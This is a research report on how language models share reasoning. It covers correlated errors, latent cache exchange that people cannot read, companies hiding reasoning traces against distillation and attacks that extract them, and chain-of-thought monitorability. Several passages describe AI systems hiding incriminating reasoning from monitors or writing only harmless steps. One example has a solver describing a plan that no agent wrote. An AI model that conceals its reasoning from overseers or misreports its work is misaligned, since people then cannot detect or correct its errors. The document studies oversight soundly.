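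Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If one accepts a share $a$ of false claims and the other a share $b$, and the correlation between these errors is $\rho$, the rate is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written verdicts, this doubles to 8%. If a shared trace makes the two models always answer alike, the correlation is 1 and both accept a false claim 20% of the time, as often as one model alone.

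In the same example, suppose each model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One acceptance then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 90/20, or 4.5, and two independent acceptances multiply them by about 20. If both models follow the same trace, two acceptances multiply the odds by only 4.5. Adding more receivers that follow the trace would not help, because they would all repeat one piece of evidence.

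Batra and colleagues found that three copies of a model agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debating than after reconsidering separately. In longer debates, the three copies' votes provided little more independent evidence than one vote. Debate was still about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the copies' first answers for two of the three models. Reading each other's reasoning can therefore make models more accurate while making their agreement a less reliable sign that the answer is right.

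Using different models does not reliably solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues found that models from different families made less correlated errors, but these pairs accepted the same false claims almost as often as pairs from the same family, because differences in accuracy mattered more. The models in these experiments judged claims separately, whereas reading a shared trace would give even unrelated models a common source of error.

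Agreement among receivers shows that a trace leads different models to the same conclusion. This helps decide when a provider can stop writing, as in the scheme by Cheng and colleagues, but receivers can also agree on a mistake if it is clearly written. To use agreement as evidence that an answer is right, a system needs some answers from models that have not read the trace. It could record each receiver's answer before showing it the trace, or never show the trace to one of the receivers. Either option takes extra computation, which reduces the saving that sharing was meant to provide.

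Disagreement with the trace may be more informative. If two receivers read a trace that points to 805 gems and both answer 595, the trace cannot have caused their agreement. They could still share a misconception from training, but their agreement is a good reason to check the provider's work.

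## Exchanging internal states instead of readable text

In most of the methods so far, one model writes text and another reads it, so a person can read it too. Writing is slow, so some systems have models pass on internal representations instead, which researchers call latent communication. This goes further than the shared caches of Hogwild! and Group Think, where every copy still writes out its reasoning.

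### What text costs

When models communicate in text, the provider has to write its message token by token, and the receiver then has to process it. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, timed both steps with two small models, and nearly all the delay came from writing. The provider took 1,312 milliseconds to write 80 tokens. The receiver took 32 milliseconds to process a prompt that included them, 5 more than it took to process the question alone.

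Writing also discards information. A token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens carries at most $\log_2 V$ bits, or 15 to 17 bits according to *Beyond Tokens*, Yingzhuo Liu's survey of latent communication. The model chooses that token using an internal vector of thousands of numbers. In the gem problem, a model might assign a probability of 90% to 140 rubies and 10% to 210. If it writes only "140", the receiver gets no sign of the doubt. But a longer message can express doubt in words, and much of what a vector could hold may be useless to the receiver.

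### Cache-to-Cache

In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the same question and fill their own caches. The provider writes nothing. An extra network, the fuser, combines the two caches, and the receiver answers from the result. At layer $n$ of the receiver, the new cache is

$$C_n^{\text{new}} = C_n + F_n\left(C_n, C_{m(n)}^{\text{provider}}\right)$$

Here $C_n$ is the receiver's own cache at that layer, $m(n)$ is the matching layer of the provider and $F_n$ is the fuser. The fuser adds to the receiver's cache, so the receiver keeps its own encoding of the question. Average accuracy was 20.7% when the researchers replaced the cache and 44.9% when they added to it. Letting the fuser learn which layers to change raised accuracy to 48.0%.

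Only the fuser needs training. Fu and colleagues trained it on 500,000 general examples, which took 45 to 54 hours of processor time per pair of models. The two models can differ in size, family and vocabulary, because the software matches tokens by their text and layers by counting back from the last. But each pair needs its own fuser in each direction, so ten models would need 90. In a preliminary test, they reduced this number by first converting all caches to a common format.

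The main tests used Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Provider | Receiver alone | With text | With cache | Speed relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.0 | 42.6 | 48.0 | 3.46× |
| Llama3.2-1B | 37.0 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 1.51× |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.0 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 14.41× |

The last speedup is so large because Qwen3-4B-Base, which has no training to follow instructions, wrote very long messages.

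The comparison with text was unequal. Text exchange used more computation per question, but it had no training, and the prompt told the provider to give one sentence of background knowledge without solving the question. A reasoning trace would have contained far more. The receiver also had only 64 tokens for its answer, so these results provide little evidence about long reasoning.

Much of the gain didn't require a different model either. Training the receiver alone on the same data raised its average to 41.5%. Using a fuser with a second copy of the receiver as provider raised it to 46.4%. Replacing that copy with Qwen2.5-0.5B added only about 1.5 points of the 11-point total gain.

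A larger fuser transferred much more from a stronger provider, Qwen3-4B. It raised the receiver's score on MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions, from 35.5% to 62.8%. But Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% by itself and was about as fast as the pair across the four benchmarks, so with these two models it would be simpler to let the larger one answer.

### LatentMAS

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that removes text from the reasoning as well as the messages. It runs one model in several roles. In the sequential version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn, and only the solver writes text.

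Normally, a model uses the vector $h$ from its last layer to choose a token, then looks up that token's input vector for the next step. LatentMAS skips the choice and feeds $h$ back in. Since $h$ doesn't have the form of an input vector, the software first converts it:

$$e = hW_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{+} W_{\text{in}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the input vectors of all tokens, $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the vectors that turn $h$ into token scores, and the plus sign marks an approximate inverse. In effect, $W_a$ converts the mixture of tokens that $h$ represents into the same mixture of input vectors. The software computes $W_a$ once from the model's weights, so nothing needs training.

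The agent typically takes 40 to 80 of these steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent, which places it before its own. The cache covers the question and instructions as well as the latent steps. All agents must have layers of the same shape, and in the experiments they were the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026), a later system that also passes caches, has the same restriction. Even when the shapes match, one model may not be able to use another's cache correctly, because models with different weights may store the same information differently.

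Zou and colleagues argue that latent steps can hold far more than tokens. If $d$ is the length of the vector and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the number of tokens needed to express $m$ latent steps in full is at least

$$\frac{d\,m\,\log 3}{\log |V|}$$

For Qwen3-14B, this is about 471 tokens per step, or nearly 19,000 for 40 steps. The proof assumes that a vector combines $d$ independent features, each present, absent or reversed. Under that assumption, it gives the capacity of the steps, not how much useful reasoning they contain.

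The table shows results for Qwen3-14B in the sequential version. Each cell gives accuracy, average output tokens and the time for a run.

| Benchmark | One model | Text between agents | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.7%, 1,118, 536 s | 93.8%, 3,324, 3,729 s | 95.2%, 644, 1,952 s |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 64.7%, 1,746, 1,360 s | 80.3%, 3,444, 4,142 s | 80.7%, 1,841, 1,420 s |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,263, 1,018 s | 63.3%, 32,092, 4,554 s | 66.7%, 10,593, 1,149 s |
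| GPQA | 48.5%, 5,547, 1,043 s | 51.5%, 12,676, 9,714 s | 52.0%, 5,454, 1,475 s |

Zou and colleagues report that, across nine benchmarks, the sequential version used 70.8% fewer tokens than text exchange and was four times as fast. They also report 2.8% higher accuracy, which seems to be a relative figure, since the average lead in their Qwen3 results is about 1.5 percentage points. On AIME 2024, the sequential version solved one more problem out of 30 than text exchange did.

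The text system had more computation than LatentMAS but used it poorly. On AIME 2024, it wrote nearly three times as many tokens as a single model and solved no more problems. Three independent attempts and a vote would have taken about as much computation, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. LatentMAS was slower than a single model in every row of the table.

Zou and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately with Qwen3-8B. When agents reasoned in latent steps but communicated in text, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. However, the next agent received only the last 128 tokens of that text. The ordinary text system had no such limit and scored 92.3%.

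### Whether the receiver uses the message

If the content of a latent message matters, replacing it with the message for another problem should lower accuracy. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, made this swap in LatentMAS, where the message is a cache. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K with either the right cache or the wrong one. Across seven tests with Qwen3 models, the swap never changed accuracy by more than 1.52 points. Replacing the cache with random numbers reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the cache did affect the receiver's output.

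They conclude that the right content adds less than 2.8 points, a margin they took from Zou and colleagues' headline figure. A benefit of 1.5 points would be consistent with that conclusion, but the confidence intervals they report rule it out in four of the seven tests.

The cache's content mattered a great deal when only the provider had the necessary facts. In another test, the provider read four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it scored about 24%, roughly chance. A cache of facts from a different question misled it. About 64% of its answers followed the wrong facts, and it scored 11%.

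Cache-to-Cache did badly on the same test. With the released fuser from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, the receiver scored 23.0% with the right caches and 22.7% with the wrong ones, compared with 99.8% when the facts were in its prompt as text. Fu and colleagues had trained their fusers with both models reading the same input, so the test required something the fuser had not been trained to do. Cheng, Das and Ramnath do not dispute the gains on ordinary benchmarks.

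*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found that message content had a larger effect in some cases. On 60 competition problems, LatentMAS messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.00 points over no message. Messages from other problems raised it by 8.33 points, so the other 6.67 points came from having the right content. For Qwen3-8B, on 40 problems, 8.13 points of the 10.00-point gain came from having any message.

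They also gave the receiver a message it had generated itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did not do detectably better with the other agents' messages than with its own. On the competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 10 points higher with the other agents' messages (confidence interval 2.5 to 20). Whether a separate agent helps thus seems to depend on the model and the task.

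Later work suggests receivers don't need the whole cache. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a follow-up that keeps only 10–20% of the positions at each handover. Zhang and Emu note that compressed caches can match or beat full ones on several benchmarks. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) extends latent messages to models that draft a whole passage and refine it in stages.

### Turning internal messages into text

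LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent writes a text response from the same context as its latent steps. The agents don't pass this text on, and it is only a clue to what the latent steps contain. In one problem, a doll costs as much as three action figures. In its debug text, the refiner mistakenly added the price of a toy car to the doll's price, and the solver made the same mistake, answering $54 instead of $50.

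Zou and colleagues checked 100 such cases. The debug text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text is a second attempt at the same task rather than a translation. An easy problem will usually produce a correct text and a correct answer, and an ambiguous sentence can cause errors in both attempts independently.

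Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small network to read the messages directly. The network chooses among possible answers to set questions, such as whether a message contains a certain fact, rather than translating the message freely. The provider also makes a public statement, and the software raises an alarm if the statement doesn't match the facts in the cache. In artificial tasks with Qwen3-4B, the software detected 93.1% of substituted messages with a target false alarm rate of 5%. The network reads a compressed version of the cache, so it cannot detect changes that the compression removes.

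In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an internal vector in free-form English, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). Training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the original vector.

Descriptions of a model's internal vectors can reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging attributes such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language when it read descriptions of its own internal vectors than when it read the original text.

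*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that the describing model is not just guessing at the nearby text. Three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different word, received the same text, but their descriptions differed. The describing model may still add content of its own, a concern raised in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

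Scale is another obstacle. The autoencoder for Qwen3-8B reads one vector from one layer at one token, but a cache covering 1,000 tokens across that model's 36 layers has 36,000 sets of keys and values. Their meaning may also depend on how the receiving model combines them.

### What a human reader loses

When agents exchange text, an overseer can find and correct the message in which a mistake first appears. In LatentMAS, only the solver's text is available. In one published example, the solver calculates how many bees return to a hive and refers to "the refiner's plan", but the refiner never wrote one. An overseer can check the solver's arithmetic but not whether the solver describes the plan accurately.

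Cache-to-Cache has the same problem. On an accounting question, Qwen3-0.6B chose the correct answer, $2,500, on its own. After it received the cache of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had chosen $3,700, it also chose $3,700 and left $1,200 of unpaid salaries out of its calculation. Its text shows the omission but not that another model caused it.

Some systems exchange both text and internal states. When Fu and colleagues had the provider write an interpretation of each GSM8K problem and also fused the caches, accuracy reached 78.0%, compared with 61.2% for text alone and 62.6% for the cache alone. An overseer can read the interpretation but not the fused caches, which added nearly 17 points over text alone.

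*HyLaT* (2026) also has agents exchange both text and latent tokens. The model's attention scores suggest that, in the second round, each agent's latent tokens drew mainly on the other agent's. The researchers caution that attention does not establish cause, but if the pattern reflects real influence, a person who reads only the text will miss part of the exchange.

Supporters of latent communication can reply that text is an incomplete record too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 left out how it actually got the answer, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out that written explanations can omit factors that influenced a model. Overseers may therefore lose less information than it seems when caches replace text.

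The reply is right about how a provider reached its conclusion, but not about what the provider sent. If a receiver gets only text, an overseer with a copy has the entire message, even if some of its meaning is hard to detect. The overseer may not be able to tell from a provider's trace why it settled on 210 rubies, but can still see the figure and correct it. If the provider sends a cache instead, the overseer can store every number in it and still not know that it contains the mistake. Swapping caches can show that a message changed the answer, but the overseer would need another method to find out what was wrong with the message.

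## Why AI companies hide reasoning traces, and what that prevents

When models exchange caches, an overseer can't read the reasoning because no model wrote it down. Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do write theirs down, but the companies give customers only a summary, an encrypted copy or both. This limits which sharing methods work with these models and who can check their reasoning.

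### What developers receive

Developers use a closed model through an API, which takes requests from their software and returns the model's output. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, the API does not return the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, though for the newest models they may have to verify their organization first. OpenAI charges for the reasoning as output and reports how many tokens it took. In one sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so a customer could read only the other 162. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the customer may pay without getting an answer.

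Anthropic also returns a summary in place of Claude's raw reasoning, and developers can turn the summary off. In October 2025, Anthropic had a separate model write these summaries. The sample code in Google's *Gemini が考えています* similarly requests a summary of Gemini's reasoning.

All three companies can also give developers an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Many applications resend the whole conversation with each request, and including the encrypted copy lets the model pick up its earlier reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that sending developers this copy saves the companies from storing the reasoning themselves.

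Anthropic also uses the encrypted copy to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. This check is meant to stop customers from inserting text into the model's thinking, as Li and Goyal did with open-weight models. The check would also block helpful corrections.

Developers can read everything an open-weight model writes, including its reasoning. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) uses OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models to show how little separates reasoning from other output. The model writes one marker before its reasoning and another before its answer, and software uses these markers to send the two parts to different places. Ronacher adds that open models' traces can be long and confusing, which is a good reason to keep them apart from the answer but not necessarily to hide them.

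Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the companies' policies in March 2025. OpenAI's API returned no reasoning at all, while the APIs for DeepSeek's reasoning model and Claude 3.7 could return it. Anthropic switched to returning summaries with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a June 2025 post from the Social Science Research Council, still described Anthropic's policy as the most transparent.

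### Moving a conversation to another company's model

Suppose a developer's coding assistant uses Gemini 3 to look for a bug. Gemini reasons about the likely cause and outputs a request for a list of files. The assistant's software fetches the list, and the developer then switches to Claude to finish the job. Claude can read the original question, Gemini's request and the list, because they are all plain text. But Gemini's reasoning is in what Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes as an encrypted representation of the model's thinking. Anthropic has no key to it, so Claude has to work out the likely cause again. If the developer requested a summary of Gemini's reasoning, Claude can read that, but it may lack the detail Gemini was building on.

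A conversation can break even if it uses only Gemini. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, Gemini 3 requests fail if a signature is missing while the model is using tools. *Thought Signatures Implementation for Gemini 3 Models*, a technical note for the Zed code editor, describes this failure in requests sent through two intermediary services, OpenRouter and Copilot. The first request for a list of files worked, but when the editor sent back the result, Google's API rejected it because the signature had been lost on the way.

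Closed models from different companies can therefore exchange only what they write outside their hidden reasoning. That is enough for debate, voting and some methods based on summaries, such as the one Venkatraman and colleagues tried with Gemini 3 Flash. Other methods would require access to the reasoning itself, such as having one company's model continue another's partial reasoning, inserting text to steer it, or having the two models take turns writing a single trace.

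### The case for hiding

AI companies hide reasoning traces mainly to guard against distillation, which lets a competitor acquire a model's abilities in much less time and at much lower cost than developing them independently. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

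Anthropic also gives a safety reason. Its models have safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a model that learns from their output may gain the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, makes the same argument but notes that developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. (A student can also pick up its teacher's weaknesses, such as poor recovery from distractions.)

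Hiding traces helps only if a student model learns more from them than from what customers can already see. OpenAI tested this in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that users see and another on the full traces. It then gave both copies a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

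The table shows the percentage scores reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news article. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test. The largest reasoning budget was about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count.

| Test and condition | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
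|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, budget of about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 30.6 | 38.4 |

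When allowed to reason at length, the student trained on full traces did better on both tests. OpenAI concludes that training on traces of permitted work can teach a model skills beyond that work. The ExploitBench result supports this, since the teacher's security tasks were defensive and the test measures the ability to attack.

On a small budget, students trained on summaries did better than students trained on full traces. Training on full traces may teach students to reason at length, so they use up the budget before they finish, while training on summaries teaches them to be brief. An attacker who wants the strongest possible model would use the larger budget, so this reversal doesn't weaken OpenAI's case much. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used only one student model and one training procedure. OpenAI says it is continuing the work with others.

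Anthropic found a similar gap in ordinary programming. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 reports that student models trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while those trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%. Students also learned a good deal from the summaries, but measuring how much would require the score of a student trained on neither.

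Hiding reasoning from users may also make it easier for the company to monitor. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it worried that showing traces to users would create pressure to train the model to write more acceptable ones. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* explains that such training could teach the model to leave bad thoughts out of the trace while still acting on them. Leaving the reasoning unmoderated avoids that pressure, but the traces may then contain harmful material. Panfilov and colleagues found hazardous information in the hidden reasoning of models whose visible answers had refused the request. This is a reason not to publish raw traces to everyone, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a trusted auditor.

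Some developers doubt that distillation deserves so much alarm. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry-standard technique and says that using closed APIs for it has long been a grey area. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Elon Musk faced questions in court about whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. These examples weaken the claim that distillation is an unusual form of wrongdoing, but they don't address the concern about safeguards, which depends on what the student model can do, not on how common distillation is.

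### How well the hiding works

Until recently, the companies' methods for hiding reasoning were weak. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported recovering hidden reasoning from models by all three companies. They could not compare the recovered text with the originals, but on 120 programming problems its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the companies had charged for. They told the companies about the weakness before publishing and suggested fixes.

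The researchers also showed that hiding reasoning can put customers' privacy at risk. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including encrypted reasoning that they can't read and so can't check for secrets. The researchers collected 315,320 blocks of this encrypted reasoning from public sources and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords, keys or other credentials. Some of the personal information was never typed by the user, because the model had drawn it from its memory of them.

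Others were already extracting reasoning on a large scale. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI noticed a campaign on 1 July that grew to 16,000 requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had identified 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. It attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, but published no evidence.

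OpenAI has since trained its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. Separate classifiers check incoming requests and scan the model's answers and the instructions it sends to its tools for leaked reasoning. Investigators also look for groups of accounts that seem to be working together. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

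To measure the effect, OpenAI had six attacking models try to extract reasoning. They could change tactics but had only the information available to an outside user. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the answer in progress, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the protections changed between the two tests, so the figures can't show how much any one measure contributed.

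Even a 0.2% success rate could be useful to an organized attacker. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples produced strong results in competition mathematics. Collecting 1,000 traces would take about 1,850 attempts at a 54.0% success rate and 500,000 at 0.2%. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, so 500,000 attempts would take roughly 750 accounts, or more if the company closed them early. Collecting hundreds of thousands of traces would be much harder.

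Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a similar improvement, with attackers collecting about 90 to 99 percent less data.

### Reconstructing what the companies hide

An attacker may not need the original traces. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) showed that a model can write plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and, if available, a summary. Student models trained on this artificial reasoning did better in mathematics, science and programming than those trained on the answers and summaries alone. The artificial reasoning can be useful to a student model even if it doesn't match the teacher model's actual reasoning.

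This affects how to interpret OpenAI's experiment, in which the weaker student learned directly from summaries. An attacker who first expanded the summaries into full reasoning might close some of the gap. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that when students had further reinforcement learning, data that anyone can get from current APIs improved their reasoning as much as full hidden traces did.

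OpenAI's student models also received a little reinforcement learning, which had a mixed effect on the gap. At the largest budget, the gap narrowed from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but widened from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. Longer training might have narrowed both. Full traces may also matter more for difficult security work than for the reasoning that Javaheri and colleagues tested. Hiding exact traces probably makes copying slower and more expensive without preventing it, though no one has yet compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

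### What the protections cost developers

OpenAI's newest models tie each piece of reasoning to the messages before it. If a developer's software changes an earlier message, OpenAI discards all the reasoning that followed. For example, if an agent has used its tools 30 times and the software shortens the tenth result to save space, the model loses all its reasoning after that result, which covers 20 more tool uses. It may have to think the problem through again, adding cost and delay, and its answer may be worse.

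Developers may make such changes for ordinary reasons, for example to replace old messages with a summary or adjust settings partway through. OpenAI advises them to add to the end of a conversation and leave the rest unchanged, and it offers a tool that shortens conversations without losing later reasoning.

Anthropic has introduced similar limits. According to 许, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation history of Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organization that made the original request can reuse reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

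Classifiers can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic says its false alarm rate is below 0.1% and charges for blocked requests, while OpenAI's report gives no rate. Such a filter made GPT-5.6 Terra refuse to check the spelling of the blog post about reasoning traces, so Ronacher had to use Kimi instead.

### What customers and auditors can't check

Losing early warning of agents' mistakes may be more serious. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for the reasoning and need a record of it when agents do complicated tasks unsupervised. The first sign that an agent is going wrong is often in its trace, so without the trace, a faulty process may run longer and do more damage before anyone notices. O'Shei offers no measurements and concedes that traces are not always reliable. But the companies evidently value traces for the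 same purpose, since OpenAI calls keeping its models' reasoning monitorable a core research goal.

The provider can still monitor the raw reasoning for dangerous behaviour, but it is less likely to notice that an agent has misunderstood a customer's business, a mistake the customer might spot at once.

Summaries can fill only part of this gap. For the gem problem, a summary might read, "I worked out the number of rubies, then the emeralds, and added everything up." That fits both the correct solution, which ends at 595, and the one that misreads the question and ends at 805. A more detailed summary would reveal the mistake, but the customer can't tell what a summary has left out. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* made this point in 2025, when outsiders had no tools for checking summaries against the full reasoning.

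The post's strongest argument is that outside auditors can't check how well a company's monitoring works if only the company has the traces and records of what its models did next. Researchers need many of both to find out whether traces predict harmful behaviour. The post therefore calls for graduated access. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators could audit how high-risk systems reach decisions.

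Raw traces wouldn't answer every question, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. But outsiders need access to the traces to measure how often this mismatch occurs in closed models.

### Tiered access

Chen and colleagues propose a more detailed version of graduated access, with three groups of users.

| Users | What they would get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
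| Academic and non-commercial researchers | Full raw traces, with extra data such as confidence scores | Ethics review for sensitive subjects, removal of personal information, no unauthorized redistribution or commercial use |
| Businesses | Restricted access under licence | Fees based on risk, use and company size; outside audits; a ban on reverse engineering |
| General public | A complete but concise explanation in plain language | A warning that the model may be wrong, and that an expert should check medical, financial or legal decisions |

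The public tier resembles the summaries companies already offer, since its explanations leave out repetition and false starts. The main change would be regular audits to check that these explanations are clear and safe.

The academic tier conflicts with the companies' main reason for secrecy. Chen and colleagues want researchers to use traces to study how models reason and to develop small models by distillation. A rule against redistributing the traces may not prevent the harm OpenAI describes, because a researcher could train a model on them and publish its weights. The terms would also have to cover models trained on the traces, or the tier would have to exclude distillation.

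Several groups would share enforcement. AI developers would check users' identities and run the technical safeguards, universities would handle ethics reviews, and independent auditors would inspect high-risk uses. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the EU's AI Office would oversee the system and penalize violations. A business that broke the terms of its licence could permanently lose access and be fined up to twice its licence fee.

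Such penalties would mostly deter organizations that have given their real names and have something to lose, but the alleged distillers in Anthropic's report used fraudulent accounts. A company that paid $100,000 for a licence would risk a fine of at most $200,000, which is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each treated distillation by Chinese firms as a breach of their terms of service, which are a contract. A licence would add another contract, so it would do little against a foreign competitor that already ignores the existing one.

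Who decides which users qualify also matters. In October 2025, Anthropic told customers who needed full reasoning from its Claude 4 models to contact its sales team, which could grant access in rare cases. A company that makes these decisions alone could turn away its critics, so an auditor's access would be more credible if a regulator or another independent body granted it.

Tiered access is probably easiest to arrange for auditors. They could read traces on the company's own computers without taking copies, and they would need only enough to test a specific claim. Access is harder to arrange for customers who want early warning, because they would need the traces of every task as it runs, which is also what someone trying to distill the model would want. A provider could run a check chosen by the customer on the hidden reasoning and return only an alert, but the customer would have to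 trust the result. Neither arrangement would let a customer take a half-finished line of reasoning to another company, because that company's model can continue only from text it can read.

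## Human oversight of reasoning that several models write

An overseer who can read a whole shared trace still has to judge how much it reveals about what the models are doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The trace is only part of that evidence, and its value depends on why models write down their reasoning.

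### Why hard problems may force reasoning into text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two reasons a model may write out its reasoning. It may be unable to do the task otherwise, or it may do so out of habit, even when it doesn't need to. An overseer can rely more on written reasoning when the model needs it for the task, because training or a change of circumstances could remove the habit.

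Their argument that models need to write out long reasoning rests on the design of transformers, which nearly all leading models use. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but not back down. To use a result from a high layer in a low one, the model has to write it as a token and read that token as new input. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through it.

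Suppose a model's layers can carry out ten dependent steps before the model has to write something. If a problem takes 25 steps, the model must write down an intermediate result at least twice. If a new design raises the limit to 30 steps, the model can solve the same problem while writing only the answer.

The argument shows that the text must contain some of the information the model uses, but not that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect that people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Even then, a model could do its incriminating reasoning internally and write only harmless steps. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

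Sharing may create a further need for models to write down their reasoning. A model that can work out a result internally, such as a count of 140 rubies, must still write it down before another model can start from it. This is an inference from how text-based sharing works. The need to write offers limited protection, because the first model has to pass on its result but not how it got it, and a capable receiver may not need the result. Models that exchange caches can avoid text altogether.

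### Signs that the need is weakening

Korbak and colleagues warned that new designs could let models reason at length without writing text. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may have such a design. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite press reports that the model is a looped transformer, which can do more reasoning before it writes anything. They add that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

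Ordinary improvements to models may have a similar effect. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that models can do more without writing out their reasoning when their initial training gives them lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link. If the link is causal, a developer who makes a model better at predicting text also reduces its need to write out its reasoning.

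AISI found similar evidence in its tests of new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

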